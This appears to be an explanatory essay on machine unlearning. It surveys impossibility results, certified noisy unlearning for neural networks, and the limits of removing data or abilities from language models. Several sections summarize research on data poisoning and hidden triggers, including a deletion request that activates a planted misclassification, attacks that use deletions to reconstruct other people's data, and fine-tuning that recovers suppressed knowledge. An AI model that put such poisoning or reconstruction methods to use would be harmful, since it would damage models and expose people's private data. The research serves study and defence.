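### What has to be stored

The 2021 algorithm stores d² numbers in addition to the model. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) ask whether a company could store nothing extra. They call this forget-only unlearning because the algorithm sees only the trained model and the points to delete. They prove that it is impossible for some learning algorithms.

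Their simplest example is a threshold learner, which classifies whole numbers as negative below some cutoff and positive from there on. The standard version sets the cutoff at the smallest number labeled positive in the training set. Suppose that number is 40 in two datasets, but the next positive is 41 in one and 90 in the other. Both datasets produce a cutoff of 40. If somebody asks to delete the 40, the correct new cutoffs are 41 and 90, but a forget-only algorithm receives the same inputs both times and can't determine which is right.

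The smallest possible ε grows with the number of lookalike datasets. If K datasets give the same model but well-separated retrained models, the algorithm must split its probability among K answers, so at least one gets no more than 1/K. If an empty request also leaves a model nearly unchanged, ε must be at least about ln K, which is 6.9 for a thousand datasets. For a hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, just two datasets with the same model can have retrained models arbitrarily far apart after one deletion. If the algorithm adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size, no finite ε then works for all datasets.

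Forget-only unlearning can still succeed if the model carries more information. To measure how much, Radić and colleagues divide the numbers from 1 to N into n equal bins and draw one training point at random from each. The first m − 1 points are negative and the rest positive, so the standard learner returns point m. Since the bins are fixed, the output reveals only where point m lies within its bin, which is log(N/n) bits.

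Now consider m possible deletion requests, where request i removes the i smallest positive points and enough negative ones to bring the total to m. The correct new model is then point m + i. The company doesn't know in advance which request will arrive, so the model has to contain enough information to recover every point from m + 1 to 2m. These points are independent, so supporting all m requests takes about m·log(N/n) bits, or somewhat less if the algorithm may sometimes be wrong.

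For example, with 1,000 training points and N = 1,024,000, each bin holds 1,024 numbers and the ordinary model carries 10 bits. Supporting 100 deletions takes about 1,000 bits. Storing the 101 smallest positive points, which takes 1,010 bits, is enough because 100 deletions can't remove them all. If m is half of n, the model has to hold about half of the information in the dataset.

Some learners therefore have to remember information in order to forget it, which is the paradox in the 2021 paper's title, but they can store that information outside the model. Radić and colleagues' example of ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, shows what the 2021 algorithm gains by storing a Hessian. Suppose a category has C examples labeled +1 and C labeled −1. Its fitted coefficient is zero whatever C is. Deleting one +1 example changes the correct coefficient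 to −1/(2C − 1 + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, that is −1/2 if C is 1 but −1/6 if C is 3. The algorithm can't work out C from the trained coefficients, but it can from the Hessian, whose diagonal entry for the category is 2C + λ. One Newton step then gives the exact coefficient.

The threshold learner has no such compact summary. The Hessian's size depends only on d, but the memory this learner needs grows with m, even though its model is a single number. Cherapanamjeri, Sekhari and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 for methods that may also keep statistics separate from the model. According to Radić and colleagues, the lower bound on memory in that work depends on the eluder dimension of the set of possible models, which is roughly the length of the longest series of examples in which the earlier labels never determine the next one.

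## What the results imply for removing data and abilities from current models

The 2021 paper's claims cover only the deletion of training points under convex losses. Sekhari and colleagues left other losses to future work and didn't discuss removing abilities. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Kamath and Sekhari, who both worked on the 2021 paper too, lists harmful knowledge, bias and toxicity among the things developers may want to remove from a trained model. The 2021 theorems don't cover these uses, or even deleting one training photo from a neural network.

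### Certified deletion from neural networks

The obvious obstacle is the size of the Hessian. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. Storing them at four bytes each takes four exabytes, a billion times the size of the model.

Even with unlimited storage, a company couldn't rely on the proof unless its model had a convex loss. Suppose a model has one parameter w and its training loss is (w² − 1)² + sw, where s is the average of many labels that are each +1 or −1. With 501 positive labels and 500 negative ones, s is about 0.001 and the loss is lowest near w = −1. If two people with positive labels withdraw, s becomes negative and the lowest point jumps to near w = 1, so the 2021 bound on how far the minimum can move fails. A Newton step from the old minimum stays near −1.

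Later theory for models with many parameters mostly keeps the convexity assumption. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* identifies the main remaining challenge as checking whether its assumptions hold for transformers, the networks behind current language models. *SoK* (2026), an overview of unlearning methods, describes attempts to approximate the Newton step in deep networks, as well as methods that add noise during further training.

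The noise-based method with the fewest assumptions comes from Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*. Earlier certified methods for non-convex losses required a smooth loss, and most also required the developer to know a constant that measures the smoothness. This one assumes nothing about the loss. It shrinks the parameter vector to a length of at most C₀, then takes T gradient steps of size γ on the retained data, cutting each gradient to a length of at most C₁ and adding Gaussian noise each time. In the simplest version, the noise has variance

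σ² = 9 log(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

After the shrinking, the models from the two histories are at most 2C₀ apart for any network. Both are then trained on the same retained data, and because the gradients have limited length, each step can increase the distance between the models by at most 2C₁γ, so the noise only has to hide these limited differences.

The total noise is still very large. Koloskova and colleagues use a baseline that adds all the noise at once. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that noise is about 9,700 times as long as C₀, the maximum length of the model's parameter vector, for a model with a million parameters, and about 306,000 times as long for one with a billion. By the formula above, the noise from all T steps adds up to at least as much. Spreading it out helps because the gradient steps can repair some of the damage along the way, and the company can keep training without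 noise afterwards. That extra training doesn't weaken the guarantee, since it uses only retained data.

A second version adds a penalty that shrinks the parameters by more than half at every step. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of the original values is left, so the method comes close to retraining from a noisy starting point. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter calculation of the noise in their experiments and report better results than existing baselines. But loss of accuracy remains the main weakness of this approach. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) proposes a way to limit that loss by adding noise to one part of the parameter space at a time.

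Noisy training also does not meet the 2021 paper's storage goal, because the company has to keep all the data that nobody has asked it to delete. Because the noise grows with the number of parameters, there is little reason to expect that certified deletion from a large language model will soon take much less computation than retraining.

### Whom the guarantee protects

Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't protect against someone who kept the earlier model, as the example of the five salaries showed. This matters most for models whose developers publish the parameters for download, because they can't recall the old copies when they release a new version.

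Deleting one person's data can also expose the data of people who did not request deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, give the median as a simple example. The median of the salaries 30, 40, 50, 60 and 120 is 50. If the person earning 120 withdraws and the company reports the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 40, which is another person's salary. Cohen and colleagues concede that this example is disputable, because an exact median reveals a salary even without deletions.

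Their stronger example uses the number of values whose count in the dataset leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One person's record changes this number by at most one, so a company can publish it once, with a little noise, and reveal almost nothing about anybody. Suppose an attacker has contributed three copies of some value and deletes two of them. One copy remains, plus another if a stranger has the same value, so the statistic goes up only if the stranger is in the data. By repeatedly doing this for many values at once, the attacker can reconstruct the strangers' data even from noisy answers. For a refined version of the task, the number of records the attacker must control can grow as slowly as you like with the size of the dataset. These attacks work even with perfect retraining, so any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies, including the 2021 one, also allows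 them.

Cohen and colleagues instead propose that someone who sees the first model and then makes a series of deletions should learn nothing about the remaining people beyond what that model and the deleted values already reveal. Forget-only unlearning, which computes the new model from only the old model and the deleted points, satisfies this requirement automatically because the attacker could do the same computation. However, Radić and colleagues proved that forget-only unlearning is impossible for some learners. Stored statistics make unlearning possible for those learners, but can also cause a deletion to reveal something new about the remaining people.

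*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, which Sekhari wrote with Linda Lu and Karthik Sridharan, assumes an attacker who sees only what the system still stores after the deletion, including all of it, rather than one who knows all the retained data. Under its definition, there must be a subset S′ of the training set, fixed before any deletion requests arrive, for which the system's entire stored state after deleting a set U is nearly indistinguishable from its state after training on S′ without U.

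Under the newer definition, some deletions require no retraining. A hard-margin support vector machine depends only on its support vectors, the few points closest to the boundary between the classes. If the system stores only those, deleting any other point requires no change. When somebody deletes a support vector, the system retrains on the remaining support vectors, whereas the 2021 definition would require a model trained on all the remaining points. For linear classification, this approach achieves exact unlearning with memory that grows more slowly than the number of training points. Exact unlearning under the 2021 definition requires storing the whole dataset.

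The paper also argues that the stored subset can't reveal more about the deleted people than all the retained data would. That isn't true in general, because the deleted records can affect which other records the system keeps. Suppose a system receives records from Alice, Bob and Carol. It keeps Alice's record, plus Bob's if Alice's value is 0 or Carol's if it is 1. When it has fewer than three records, it keeps them all. After deleting Alice's record, this system satisfies the definition exactly. But the one record it still holds reveals her value, while Bob's and Carol's records together would reveal nothing about it.

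### Data that does harm

Acharya returned to deletion in *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), written with Kamath, Sekhari and others. The team showed that a deletion request can expose a model to harm from data that an attacker planted before training. The model works normally until the request, then misclassifies a particular image the attacker chose. They demonstrated this on three standard image-recognition datasets.

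The attack succeeds even when the company retrains from scratch, so it would also succeed against a perfect unlearning algorithm. The 2021 paper's limit on test loss doesn't protect against it either, because one misclassified image barely changes the average loss over all future data.

Pawelczyk and colleagues then tested whether unlearning can remove the damage from poisoned data when a developer has found every poisoned example. They ran eight practical methods, all without a certificate, on an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, trained on film reviews. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the original training compute, but none consistently matched retraining.

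Results vary a lot with the attack. In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures cut the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% achieved by retraining. Gradient ascent, which is meant to reverse the updates that came from the poisoned pictures, left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing. But continued training usually failed against poison aimed at specific test images. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that success depends heavily on the type of attack and its setting.

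Pawelczyk and colleagues also showed that a common test of unlearning, the membership inference attack, is too easy to pass. It treats low loss on an example as a sign that the model trained on it, and most of the methods did well. The researchers therefore built a more sensitive test, in which they added random noise to some training examples, recorded it, and checked after unlearning whether the model's gradients still correlated with it. For several methods the correlation remained, so the supposedly deleted examples were still affecting the model.

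One of their explanations is that poison moves the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects. In linear regression, if the clean examples are all zero in some direction, their gradient in that direction is also zero, so further training on them doesn't change the parameters there. With a small penalty on large parameters, training would undo the poison's effect, but very slowly. A Newton step would undo it at once, because it divides by the curvature. So the 2021 algorithm would do well in the case where these methods fail, but only for a loss like squared error.

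Agreement with a retrained model can also be misleading. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) used eight different methods to delete 20% of the training images from a small vision model. They froze each network and trained only a new output layer to recognize flowers. The retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy, while the unlearned models ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. The top score is doubtful evidence of successful unlearning, since the original model also scored 89.7% and both models' features were almost the same measured distance from the retrained model's.

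Dolgova and colleagues prove that deletion sometimes requires learning something new. In their construction, a small group of examples contradicts a useful pattern, so the original model relies on a shortcut instead. A model retrained without that group learns the pattern. An algorithm that only erases things from the original model can't produce this retrained model.

All these tests assume that the developer has a complete list of the bad data, which is unlikely for a dataset scraped from the web. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated 1% of the training images in most of their tests and revealed only part of the list. Retraining without 80% of the manipulated images didn't remove the harm, because the remaining 20% were enough to cause it again. Another method, which weakens the parameters most important to the listed examples, removed a hidden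 trigger with only 10% of the list, but it lowered overall accuracy and failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two classes. In a similar test with an incomplete list, Schoepf (2024), in *Potion*, found that retraining removed 41% of the poison's effect, the weakening method 83% and a new method 94%, so retraining is no longer the right standard when the list is incomplete.

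### Why deleting data need not remove an ability

Removing abilities raises the same difficulty, but more severely. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different problems. They would call the 2021 problem "untraining", because its target is a model that never saw the listed examples. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior, where the target is a model that never saw *any* example of it, listed or not.

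Removing data from a model can leave its abilities intact. Suppose a model has learned the rule y = 2x from 100 points that lie exactly on that line. If 98 people withdraw their points, retraining on the other two gives y = 2x again. The deletion is exact, with ε and δ both zero, but the model can still double any number. The better a model generalizes, the less it depends on any particular example, so deleting one changes it less. In the extreme case, a model trained with differential privacy needs no change at all when one person withdraws, however much it has learned about the subject of that person's data.

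Under deletion capacity, the 2021 measure of success, a model succeeds by doing well on new data, including data that resembles the deleted points. But a developer trying to remove an ability wants the model to do badly on such data.

Triantafillou and colleagues point out that researchers working on large pretrained models usually don't know which training examples produced which behavior, and that the texts they use for forgetting may never have been in the training set. For a general ability, such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set of examples to remove, and their definition doesn't apply.

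Language-model methods therefore train the model further on sample texts about the unwanted subject, in the hope that the effect will spread to the rest of that subject. Sometimes it spreads too little. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that methods based on gradient ascent can stop a model from producing a particular answer but not from paraphrasing it.

A stricter test is whether the knowledge can be recovered. In 2024 Deeb and Roger made language models forget a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and asked about the others. Because the facts were independent, a model could answer only if the information was still in its parameters. For facts from pretraining, which made up three of the four datasets, this recovered 88% of the original accuracy. It did not recover the fourth dataset, which consisted of invented birthdays that the models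 had learned during fine-tuning. Unlearning may delete recently added facts but only suppress older knowledge, in which case tests with invented facts make unlearning look more effective than it is. Newer methods may do better than the ones Deeb and Roger tested.

Suppression can still be useful. If people can only send prompts to a model, they can't fine-tune it to bring the knowledge back, so the company mainly has to worry about clever prompts and paraphrases. Suppression is much weaker protection for a model with public parameters, because anyone with the files can fine-tune them. Unlearning can also suppress harmful knowledge that the unlearning examples didn't cover. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a case in which a model that had unlearned the steps for theft might also lose the steps for making a bomb, without any examples about bombs.

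*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* argues that distillation, a step many developers take anyway, is a good time for a safety intervention and fits their economic incentives. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, usually to get a smaller or cheaper model. If the existing model suppresses an ability, its outputs contain few examples of it, and the new model has no old parameters in which the ability could survive.

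The other option is to filter the data before training, so that the model never learns the ability. A perfect filter would produce exactly the model that Triantafillou and colleagues set as the target. But real filters miss things, and in the tests by Goel and colleagues, leaving in a fifth of the manipulated images, or 0.2% of the training set, was enough to preserve the harm. That result may be too pessimistic about filtering dangerous knowledge, since attackers design triggers to be easy to learn from a few examples, and a difficult technical skill probably takes many more. Filtering also can't help with an existing model unless its developer is willing to pay to retrain it.
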